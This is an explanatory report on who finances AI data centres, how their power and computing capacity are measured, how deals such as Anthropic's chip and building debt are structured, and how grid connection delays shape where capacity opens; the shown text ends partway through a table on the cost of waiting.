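# Public and private investment in AI data centres: who finances them, what limits them, and which model delivers capacity

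## What is being built, and what counts as public or private?

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses computers used to train and run AI systems. It needs far more electricity than an ordinary data centre, which holds websites, bank records and company software, and the largest sites now cost tens of billions of dollars each. Private companies own the chips in the five largest operating sites. Governments buy AI computers of their own, pay private firms for computing, grant tax breaks and land, and in some countries direct the effort through companies they own or steer. Comparing these arrangements requires a common measure of size, a fixed point at which capacity counts as delivered, and a way to classify projects in which public and private parties hold different parts.

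### The layers of a data centre

The chips sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it to the air. Electricity comes from the grid through a substation, from power plants beside the site (on-site generation), or from both, and diesel generators usually cover interruptions.

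Different parties can own each of these layers, as they do at the campus in Abilene, Texas. Lancium, an energy and infrastructure company, owns the land. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), the city's economic development body, reported that Lancium had built a 200-megawatt substation there, had begun a second one five times as large, and was leasing part of the campus to Crusoe, a data-centre developer. Crusoe designs, builds and operates the buildings, and shares their financing with others. Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture for the first two buildings, to be sponsored by funds run by the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle, a cloud company, is the tenant on a long lease. Oracle also owns the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses them.

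The Abilene data centre has at least three owners, depending on whether one means the land, the buildings or the chips. The register in the Texas Comptroller's *Data Centers in Texas* lists each site's owner, occupant and operator separately. Epoch AI's database, the most detailed public record of these sites, lists the chip owner and the user, and often neither owns the building.

### Power and computing

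Engineers measure a data centre's size by its electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, equal to 1,000 MW). A 1 GW site draws about as much electricity as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

A single site has several power figures, however, each of which includes the one before. The smallest is the power used by the AI chips. Server power adds the ordinary processors, memory and other parts in the same machines, and is about 1.53 times chip power. IT power adds the switches and management computers that connect the servers, and is 1.14 times server power. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and Epoch AI puts it at about 1.4 times IT power at peak load. Together, these ratios mean that a site needs roughly 2.4 watts for every watt its AI chips use. The last ratio varies most. Epoch AI's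 *Methodology* uses a default of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

Companies do not consistently specify whether they mean IT power or facility power, which can make capacity appear to be missing. Crusoe's 2024 announcement gave 206 MW for two buildings at Abilene, and Crusoe (2025) gave 1.2 GW for eight. Four times 206 MW is only 824 MW, but the gap arises because the 2024 figure is IT power and the 2025 figure is facility power.

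Power capacity describes a site's infrastructure but is a poor guide to its computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt. The usual unit for computing is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. Epoch AI calculates it by adding up the peak speed of all the chips on a site, in 8-bit operations per second, and dividing by the H100's peak of about 1.98 quadrillion. The result is a theoretical maximum based on data sheets, and real workloads run below it.

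By late November 2026 the largest operating site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, where SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 1,246 MW of IT power running, according to Epoch AI. The table shows the five largest sites, with chip owners and users as Epoch AI lists them.

| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
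| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle, which runs on Amazon's own chips, has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing. The gap between power and computing is wider in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 40% of Colossus 2's computing per megawatt. Any comparison between countries therefore has to state both power and computing.

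Most of these numbers are outside estimates. Epoch AI counts the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimates how much heat they can remove, and infers the IT power from that. When it knows the number and type of chips, it calculates IT power from those instead, which is more reliable. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that about 80% of Epoch AI's IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors of that size could swap neighbouring rows in the table, but probably not the top and bottom ones. The 99 sites in the database total 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, and Epoch AI thinks they hold about 46% of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

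### What a gigawatt costs

In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated a typical capital cost of $44 billion per GW of server power. IT hardware (servers and networking) accounts for $30 billion, and the building, electrical and cooling equipment, construction labour and land account for the other $14 billion. The same month Epoch AI (2025) gave a typical figure of $29 billion per GW of total facility power.

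The two figures are consistent. A gigawatt of facility power has to cover cooling and losses as well as the computers, so with the ratios above it supports between 0.63 and 0.73 GW of servers. At $44 billion per GW, those servers would cost $28 billion to $32 billion, a range that contains the published figure.

Epoch AI now puts the cost at $38 billion per GW of IT power, made up of $26 billion for computing hardware and $12 billion for construction. These figures are lower than the 2025 ones almost entirely because the unit changed from server power to IT power. Dividing the 2025 figures by 1.14, the ratio of IT power to server power, gives almost the same numbers. The cost of a "1 GW data centre" can therefore be given as $29 billion, $38 billion or $44 billion, depending on which measure of power is used.

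Hardware makes up about two-thirds of the initial cost of a data centre, and it wears out sooner than the building. Epoch AI modelled a hyperscaler's site with 1 GW of IT power and estimated that it costs about $8.5 billion a year, with capital costs spread over the life of each part. The estimate rises to $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Electricity costs much less, roughly $0.6 billion a year under the model's assumptions about price and usage. Most of the money at risk in a data centre therefore belongs to whoever owns the chips, or to whoever lent the owner the money.

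Announced totals for individual projects can differ widely from these averages. Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site, which puts Abilene at $31.2 billion. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), an entry for a state economic development award, gives a figure of more than $47 billion. The corporation did not break down that sum and acknowledged that the full scale of investment would not be clear until construction ended. Both figures are best treated as rough.

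### From announcement to operation

The first public sign of a project is usually an announcement, which may name a site, a partner and a target size. The developer then needs permits and a grid connection, the approved physical link to the electricity network. American local governments typically require building, water and air-quality permits; air quality matters because backup generators and gas turbines pollute. Construction crews clear the land, build the shell and roof, and install the cooling and electrical equipment. The building then receives its first power, and the developer hands it to the tenant, who installs and tests the chips. The building is operational once the chips are running. A large campus goes through this sequence building by building, so some buildings can be operating while others are unfinished.

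Site work can start before a project's partners announce their deal. At Abilene, crews were clearing land by the end of May 2024, more than four months before Crusoe and its partners announced their joint venture. Oracle began delivering racks for the first building in June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the building was fully operational by about 26 September. The second followed in December, the next two in May 2026 and another two by September. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around 1 November, a date it inferred from the pace of the earlier buildings. Oracle's latest count, on 10 September, was six buildings and 618 MW.

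Only operational capacity, which has power and is running, can fairly count as delivered, because every earlier stage has proved unreliable. Announced capacity, for example, can pass from one company to another. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but then decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site. Anyone adding up press releases would count the same land twice, once for OpenAI and once for Microsoft, and might also count OpenAI's replacement sites.

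Forecasts for sites already under construction also change. On 30 October 2026 Epoch AI cut its projection for a campus at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100-equivalents after revising its view of which chips the site would hold. This is one of hundreds of changes logged in its *AI data centers updates*.

Even a finished building is weak evidence of operating capacity. In its April 2026 report on Stargate, the $500 billion programme of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank, Epoch AI estimated that four buildings were running at Abilene. They accounted for about 0.6 GW of facility power, out of more than 9 GW planned across seven American sites. Days later Oracle stated that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, which matches the IT power of two buildings. Epoch AI has since moved the opening of the third and fourth buildings to late May, so the facility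 power running in April was probably nearer 0.3 GW. The discrepancy came from what was happening inside two buildings that satellite images had shown as complete.

Operational capacity is the most power a site can draw. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of that, because machines sit idle or need maintenance.

### Five arrangements

The terms "public" and "private" leave out most of what matters about a project, because a government can support a project without owning any of it, and can own a computer it didn't build. This report uses five working labels to distinguish the cases.

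| Arrangement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Privately led | Private owner, private money and private customer; government applies general law only |
| Publicly assisted | Private owner, with government tax breaks, land, loans or priority treatment |
| Publicly contracted | A private company builds and runs the site; government commits to buy or subsidise the computing |
| Publicly owned | A government, public laboratory or university buys and owns the computer |
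| State-directed | Companies or funds that the state owns or steers build under a national plan |

The labels describe what government does for a project, not whether the project is a good idea. A tax exemption makes a private campus publicly assisted, but the owners still choose the customers and take the losses. A project becomes publicly contracted once a government promises to buy its computing, because taxpayers then bear some of the risk that nobody will want it.

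Privately led projects are hardest to distinguish from publicly assisted ones. Epoch AI's model of yearly costs sets sales tax at zero, on the ground that most American states exempt data-centre equipment. In Texas, for example, sites that meet conditions on investment and jobs get relief from the state's 6.25% sales tax, according to the Texas Comptroller's *State Sales Tax Exemption for Qualifying Data Centers*. If any such exemption counts as public assistance, few large American campuses would count as privately led. It is often more useful to ask how much help a site received, and whether officials negotiated it for that site or the law offers it to every site that qualifies.

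Abilene is a publicly assisted project by this test, although every layer of it is private. The city annexed more than 800 acres for Lancium's campus in 2021, and the city and county signed their first tax abatement agreements in over a decade. They amended those agreements in 2025 to cover the larger project and allow further developers such as Crusoe. The city council's abatement is 85%, according to Texas Standard's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*. The Development Corporation, which helped negotiate the terms and has an interest in presenting them well, expects the finished campus to still pay the city about $22.6 million a year in property tax for 20 years, equal to 32% of the city's 2025 property-tax budget.

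Other descriptions of the Abilene site conflict on whether it is public or private. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a ninth building, south of the existing ones, as "privately funded, on private land for private use". *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), published by Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised Blue Owl on the first phase, calls Stargate a "federal government initiative". That label is misleading for Abilene, where the documented public help came from the city and the county.

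## How is the private build-out paid for?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are the largest spenders on AI data centres, and until about 2025 they paid for nearly all of them out of their own earnings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital expenditure (capex), or spending on lasting assets such as land, buildings and chips, at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they forecast in January, and Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

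Some of this money is spent on things other than AI. Amazon's $220 billion plan for 2026 also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). But AI accounts for most of the growth in spending, and that growth has pushed these companies towards outside money.

### Cash coming in and cash going out

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in, and free cash flow is what remains after capex. When free cash flow is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

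A very profitable company can still run short of cash. It pays for a chip upfront but deducts the cost from profit over the years it expects to use the chip, a charge known as depreciation. In the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent, earned $26.2 billion. It recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation on property and equipment but spent $51.4 billion on new property and equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

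In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated when the combined capex of five hyperscalers, the four above and Oracle, would overtake their combined operating cash flow. It took both figures from the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and fitted an exponential curve to each series from the second quarter of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%, and the two curves crossed around the third quarter of 2026.

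Starting the cash-flow curve earlier moves the projected crossing to anywhere between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter. Epoch AI counted only cash payments, so it left out new finance leases, under which a company commits to years of payments but pays little at signing. It also extended past trends without modelling whether the AI spending would bring in more cash. The table compares its projected date for each company with the latest quarterly results.

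| Company | Projected crossover | Capex, latest quarter | Free cash flow, latest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | $28.5bn | −$5.4bn |
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | $78.7bn | Negative |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | $45.2bn | Positive |

The Oracle figures come from the company's filing, as reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). They cover the three months to the end of August, while the other rows cover July to September. The capex figures for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta include some lease costs, so they differ slightly from Epoch AI's cash measure.

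Combined capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle almost certainly exceeded their combined operating cash flow by the third quarter, as the trend implied. Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together fell $16.6 billion short. Amazon publishes free cash flow over twelve months, so its quarterly shortfall has to be estimated. It spent $75.9 billion in the quarter, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of its call with investors. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion over the past year, or about $42 billion a quarter, which points to a shortfall of around $34 billion. Microsoft would have needed about $50 billion of free cash flow to offset these shortfalls, more than the $45.9 billion of operating income in its *FY27 Q1* results.

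Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. Alphabet had already had two consecutive quarters of negative free cash flow, and Meta's free cash flow turned negative a year before its projected date. One-off costs explain part of this. Alphabet stockpiled its own AI chips for sale to customers and paid a European Commission fine. Over the first nine months of 2026, its capex exceeded its operating cash flow by only about $5 billion. Meta took a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), though the effect on its cash depends on when it pays.

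Free cash flow is better over a full year, but it is falling fast. Fitzgerald calculated that the four largest companies had a combined $62.4 billion in the twelve months to September, down from $150.6 billion in the twelve months to June and $209.1 billion a year earlier.

Microsoft is the exception, partly because of accounting. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, noted that Microsoft relies on finance leases more than its rivals do, and leased equipment does not reduce free cash flow when the company acquires it. Microsoft has also shifted its spending towards short-lived assets such as chips, which it can put to use quickly. These made up about 75% of its latest capex, up from half a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese report on its results.

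### Where the outside money comes from

FactSet found that the five hyperscalers' new debt equalled 9% of their capex in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the year to mid-2026. Their total debt has reached about $700 billion.

Bonds are the simplest source. The company borrows from many investors and promises to repay them from its whole business, whatever happens to any one data centre. Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in mid-2026. Investors placed orders for 2.5 times that amount, which was strong demand but weaker than the 3.2 times Amazon attracted in March. Four of the five companies owe no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, so they could borrow much more before their credit ratings suffered. Oracle owes far more relative to its earnings. On 9 July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB−, one step above speculative grade,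 citing its rising capital spending, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers.

Money raised by selling new shares never has to be repaid, but the sale leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Large technology companies had hardly raised money this way for years. In June 2026 Alphabet priced a share sale of $84.75 billion, the largest ever by a company already on the stock market. Only part of this goes to AI, because $40 billion of it is a programme that mainly covers the taxes due on employees' share awards. Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which would let it raise money without changing who controls it.

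Leasing moves the initial cost to a developer, which borrows to build a data centre that the hyperscaler promises to rent for many years. The lenders are often private credit funds, which lend money from insurers and other institutions directly to borrowers, without a public bond sale. FactSet estimated that in mid-2026 the five hyperscalers had about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that did not yet appear on their balance sheets as debts. Oracle had promised the most relative to its size, in leases that run for 15 to 19 years and start between its 2027 and 2029 financial years. By the end of September, Alphabet had $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not yet begun, and another $924 billion of purchase commitments.

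Meta set up a joint venture for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, in which it keeps a 20% share and outside investors hold the other 80%. Fitzgerald describes the same arrangement for a Meta project in Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, of which Meta has committed to fund a fifth, or about $8.2 billion. Meta will rent the finished buildings, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana, so it avoids raising four-fifths of the money at the start. The outside investors depend on Meta's rent, and on what another tenant would pay if Meta left. Fitzgerald could not tell whether Meta's reported capex includes its own fifth, so the capex totals may leave out some or all of the spending on these two campuses.

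A venture like this usually works through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created to hold one project's assets, contracts and debts. Lenders to an SPV normally have a claim on that project but not on the sponsor's other property, which limits what the sponsor can lose. The lenders can assess one building, one tenant and one lease rather than a whole corporation.

Lenders also accept chips as security. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips or space for them, have borrowed against chips because they lack the cash and credit history of a hyperscaler. Chips lose value much faster than buildings, so lenders usually want a customer to have signed a contract covering most of the chips' useful life. By 2026, loans of this kind were financing chips for the AI developer Anthropic on a much larger scale.

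Customers can also supply the capital. *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's account of Oracle's call with analysts, reports that the company signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the quarter to August that required no extra money from Oracle, because the customers paid in advance or brought their own hardware. It gives Oracle's capex forecast for the financial year as $90 billion to $95 billion, of which the company expects to pay no more than $70 billion in net cash. Government loans also fund some projects.

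### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) was then below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Investors lent $34.5 billion for the chips and about $15.2 billion for the buildings.

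The chips are TPUs, Google's own AI processors, in racks that will draw more than 1 GW. An SPV, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loan, which is secured by the racks. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, alongside Blackstone and several banks. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of deliveries. Epoch AI expected them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.

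The lenders fall into three groups, or tranches, with different claims on the same payments.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Broadcom, a chip company that helps Google make TPUs, gains when someone buys more of them. It lends nothing at the start but has given the lenders a backstop. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can either take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks and pay the A1 and A2 lenders whatever they are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

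In a simplified worst case, Anthropic would stop paying while the whole $34.5 billion was outstanding, and Broadcom would choose to sell the racks. Leaving out interest and sale costs, the losses would fall as follows.

| Racks sell for | B lenders lose | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32bn | $2.5bn | Nothing | Nothing |
| $20bn | $4.5bn | $10bn | Nothing |
| $0.5bn | $4.5bn | $29bn | $0.5bn |

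The B lenders take losses first, Broadcom second and the A lenders last. The A lenders would lose money only if the racks became almost worthless or Broadcom could not pay.

The 2.75-percentage-point gap between the A2 and B rates gives a rough price for this protection, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because A2 lenders are also ahead of B lenders in line for repayment. Buyers of the B tranche were willing to lend $4.5 billion backed only by Anthropic's payments and the racks, though at a much higher rate.

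### How lenders paid for the buildings

Anthropic rents space for the chips from Fluidstack, a neocloud, which rents it from the companies that own five data centres. Each site has its own project company, which borrows money, builds the data centre and then collects rent. The last column is the debt divided by the IT power.

| Site | Sponsor | IT power (MW) | Debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
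| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | $3.20bn | $8.5m |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | $1.73bn | $8.4m |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | $1.30bn | $7.7m |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | $3.25bn | $13.3m |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 | $5.70bn | $13.3m |
| Total | | 1,428 | $15.18bn | $10.6m |

Debt of $10.6 million per MW is close to 90% of the $12 million per MW that Epoch AI gives as a typical construction cost. At River Bend and Meridian Arc the debt exceeds $12 million per MW, though those two sites may cost more to build. Either way, lenders are supplying most of the money before the buildings can earn any rent.

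Google backs the lease at Lake Mariner, much as Broadcom backs the financing of the chips. TeraWulf supplies the site and the power, and has promised to pay for completing the buildings. Fluidstack pays rent under a ten-year lease, which it can extend twice by five years. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

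At Lake Mariner, who bears a loss depends on when it occurs. Google's support takes effect only when the lease on a building begins, so TeraWulf bears the cost of delays and overruns during construction. If TeraWulf could not finish a building, the lenders would be left with an incomplete one. Once a building is open, Fluidstack would still owe the rent if Anthropic failed to pay. If Fluidstack failed to pay, Google's support would apply. Any loss it did not cover would fall first on TeraWulf's stake in the project, then on the lenders.

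The lenders charge 7.75% at Lake Mariner, two percentage points more than the A2 lenders charge for the chips, even though Google backs the rent. Epoch AI attributes the rate to the risk of construction delays and the conditions on Google's support. The lease terms may also contribute. The chip lease lasts five years and the building lease ten, so the rent in the last five years depends on what Anthropic or another customer wants to put in the building after the first chips have aged.

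### Whether the money could run out

Epoch AI concluded from the Anthropic case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's plans when the company had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue, and they arranged much of the financing before that revenue rose sharply. By May 2026 it had passed $47 billion, which should make further borrowing easier. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public in an offering of about $81 billion, more than all the debt described above, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

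Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. It did not cite a shortage of money.

But one successful borrower is limited evidence about the whole market, and this one needed support from Broadcom and Google. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip financing as the first step in a platform for more than 20 GW by 2028, with customers including OpenAI. At the first deal's rate of up to $34.5 billion per GW, 20 GW would take about $690 billion, roughly what the five hyperscalers owe today. A backstop on the same terms would expose Broadcom to as much as $580 billion, minus what its customers had already repaid. Lenders might provide that much, but Broadcom probably could not credibly promise a backstop that large. Epoch AI expects later deals to become cheaper as investors see payments arrive, and the platform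 probably depends on that happening quickly enough for lenders to accept less protection.

Investors have meanwhile become uneasy about thin cash flow. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its third-quarter results, and Amazon's dropped about 7%. The spending was only part of the reason, since Google's search business had also grown more slowly than analysts expected. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, responded to the worry by saying, "We can fund this plan". Amazon has $578 billion of unfulfilled cloud orders, Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted business, and Oracle has $664 billion. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* noted that all five hyperscalers remain profitable and that all except Oracle hold large cash reserves.

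These order books are less reassuring than their size suggests. Oracle expects only about half of its orders to become revenue within three years. FactSet also warns that the hyperscalers depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for a large part of several order books. If either had to cut back, cloud companies would lose revenue and SPVs would lose rent at the same time.

A second doubt is how long the chips will stay useful. Companies usually assume that AI chips last five or six years, but the investor Michael Burry has argued that three or four is more realistic. FactSet expects the hyperscalers to spend $380 billion on processors and servers in 2026. Spreading that cost evenly over six years reduces profits by about $63 billion a year, and over three years by about $127 billion. A shorter life would also hurt lenders who took the chips as collateral, because the chips would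 lose value faster than the borrower repaid the loan.

The evidence so far supports the longer life. Oracle renewed or resold all the chip contracts that came up for renewal in the quarter to August at prices 20% higher than before, although most of the chips were at least four years old. FactSet found that rental rates and second-hand prices were holding up for Nvidia chips released three to six years earlier, which it attributed partly to today's shortage. Old chips sell well while customers cannot get enough new ones, but a lender would most likely have to sell them after the shortage had ended. Prices from 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what the racks would fetch in a slump, which determines whether Anthropic's B lenders get their money back.

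Many of the deals are also circular, with companies supporting their own customers. Broadcom guarantees loans that pay for chips it helps to make, and Google guarantees rent on buildings that will hold its chips. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, recorded $9.5 billion of gains on that stake in the third quarter of 2025, and built the New Carlisle campus that Anthropic uses. These deals can make demand look stronger than it is, since suppliers are helping to pay for their own sales. They also concentrate risk, because if AI spending collapsed, Broadcom would have to honour its guarantee while its chip sales were falling.

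Epoch AI considers vendor support useful because the guarantee comes from companies that know the equipment and have long records of steady income. Anthropic's case supports this view, since outside institutions supplied the cash and Anthropic's revenue comes largely from its own customers. But the terms those institutions accepted reflect Broadcom's credit more than Anthropic's, so they are weak evidence of what lenders think of AI companies on their own.

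The other questions depend on demand, because an investment bubble would mean that investors had paid for more capacity than customers will buy at a profitable price. Current demand is strong. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in the third quarter, Microsoft's Azure revenue grew 48%, and Google's cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that demand still exceeded supply.

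AI income is still far below spending. OpenAI had passed $25 billion of annualised revenue by February 2026 and Anthropic $47 billion by May, together about a tenth of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. This comparison overstates the gap, because the assets will last for years, both companies are growing fast, and the cloud companies have many other customers. But it gives a sense of how much more growth the plans assume. There were reports in July that Meta might sell spare computing capacity, which FactSet took as a sign that Meta could not use everything it was building and that others were eager to rent it.

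If that growth does not happen, the damage will depend on what the money bought. New users could take over the buildings and grid connections, as they did with much of the fibre-optic cable from the 1990s. Chips and servers, the larger part of the cost, would lose most of their value while their owners looked for customers.

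## Why does electricity decide where and when capacity opens?

Lenders can arrange billions of dollars in months, but a large supply of power can take years. A developer can find a site for a hyperscale data centre, build it and commission it in 18 to 36 months, according to Quartz (2026), citing the trade magazine *POWER*. Planning, permitting and energising the high-voltage transmission lines that feed it takes five to ten years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the largest AI sites at under two years from empty land to operation. Developers therefore look first for places that can supply power soon.

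Data centres' demand for electricity is large, though forecasts vary. 451 Research, a market-research firm cited by Quartz, expects American data centres of all kinds to draw 75.8 GW from the grid in 2026 and 134.4 GW by 2030. The Electric Power Research Institute expects them to use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, more than double today's share. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres worldwide will use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, about as much as Japan uses. AI accounts for only part of this. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state.

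Data centre demand is spread unevenly across the country. Data centres used about 26% of Virginia's electricity in 2023, and the institute projects 41% to 59% by 2030. Most of Virginia is in the territory of PJM, the largest US grid operator, which runs the network and the wholesale power market for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM has forecast that its peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of that. PJM's *Planning* forecasts a summer peak of 220 GW in about 15 years, compared with the record of 165 GW set in 2006.

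### How a site gets connected

The process starts with a load request, in which the developer tells the local utility how many megawatts it wants, where and by when ("load" means anything that draws power). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission in the US. Its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes the steps in PJM and in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers part of the central United States.

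Engineers then simulate the network with the new load attached to check whether lines would overheat, voltage would stay within limits and equipment could survive a fault. They then list the upgrades needed and estimate their cost and the connection date. SPP asks for a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit, plus another $200,000 if the load needs a detailed study of very fast electrical disturbances. FERC expects these deposits to discourage speculative requests. They may deter small speculators, but $310,000 is trivial to a developer planning a $44 billion campus, who can afford to ask several utilities for the same power.

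AI sites need extra checks because they can stop drawing power all at once. On 22 July 2026, data centres using nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on the network. PJM (2026) called this the largest such transfer in its history and reported effects on voltage and frequency across the eastern half of the country's grid. PJM has since proposed rules that would keep large computing loads connected through such disturbances. SPP requires the operator to be able to disconnect a large load remotely and normally limits changes in its demand to 20 MW a minute. At that rate, a 1 GW campus would take 50 minutes to start up or shut down.

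Requests to connect to the grid usually wait in a queue, because the result of each study depends on which earlier projects go ahead. PJM, however, keeps no queue for loads and instead relies on utilities to report the large customers they expect, which it adds to its demand forecast (PJM, 2026). Power plants do wait in a PJM queue, so a data centre can clear its utility's study and still depend on new generators that are in that queue.

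Next the utility builds the network upgrades, such as stronger wires, new lines or larger transformers. The developer often builds the substation that reduces the voltage for the site, as Lancium did at Abilene. Finally, the utility tests the protective equipment and energises the connection, often in stages, so a campus can open its first buildings before its full supply is ready.

Waiting for equipment also causes delays. Quartz, citing data from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reports average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up transformers that connect power plants to the grid. The table compares these waits with construction times and the time PJM takes to study a request.

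| Stage or item | Time |
|---|---|
| Largest AI sites, from empty land to operation | Under 2 years |
| Hyperscale data centre, from siting to commissioning | 1.5 to 3 years |
| PJM study of new generation or large-load service | About 2 years |
| Large power transformer | About 2.5 years |
| Step-up transformer for a power plant | About 2.8 years |
| Gas turbine | Up to 7 years |
| New transmission line | 5 to 10 years |

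Some of these steps run in parallel, and a site that needs no new power line can skip the longest one. But even if a developer orders a transformer on the day construction starts, the building may be finished before the transformer arrives.

Waits in Europe can be as long. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned that large new connections in three west London boroughs might have to wait until 2035, partly because data centres had taken up the spare capacity. Britain has since offered priority to selected zones. EirGrid, the Irish grid operator, in effect stopped offering new data-centre connections around Dublin and did not expect to resume before 2028. Ireland's regulator adopted a policy in December 2025 requiring new data centres to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the power they request.

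### What a year of waiting costs

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a campus with 1 GW of server power costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for servers and networking. For illustration, we assume that investors want a return of 8% a year, close to the 7.75% that lenders charge at Lake Mariner.

| What stands idle | Money tied up | Cost of one year's wait |
|---|---|---|
| Building and electrical equipment | $14bn | $1.1bn |
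| The same, plus chips | $44bn | $3.5bn |

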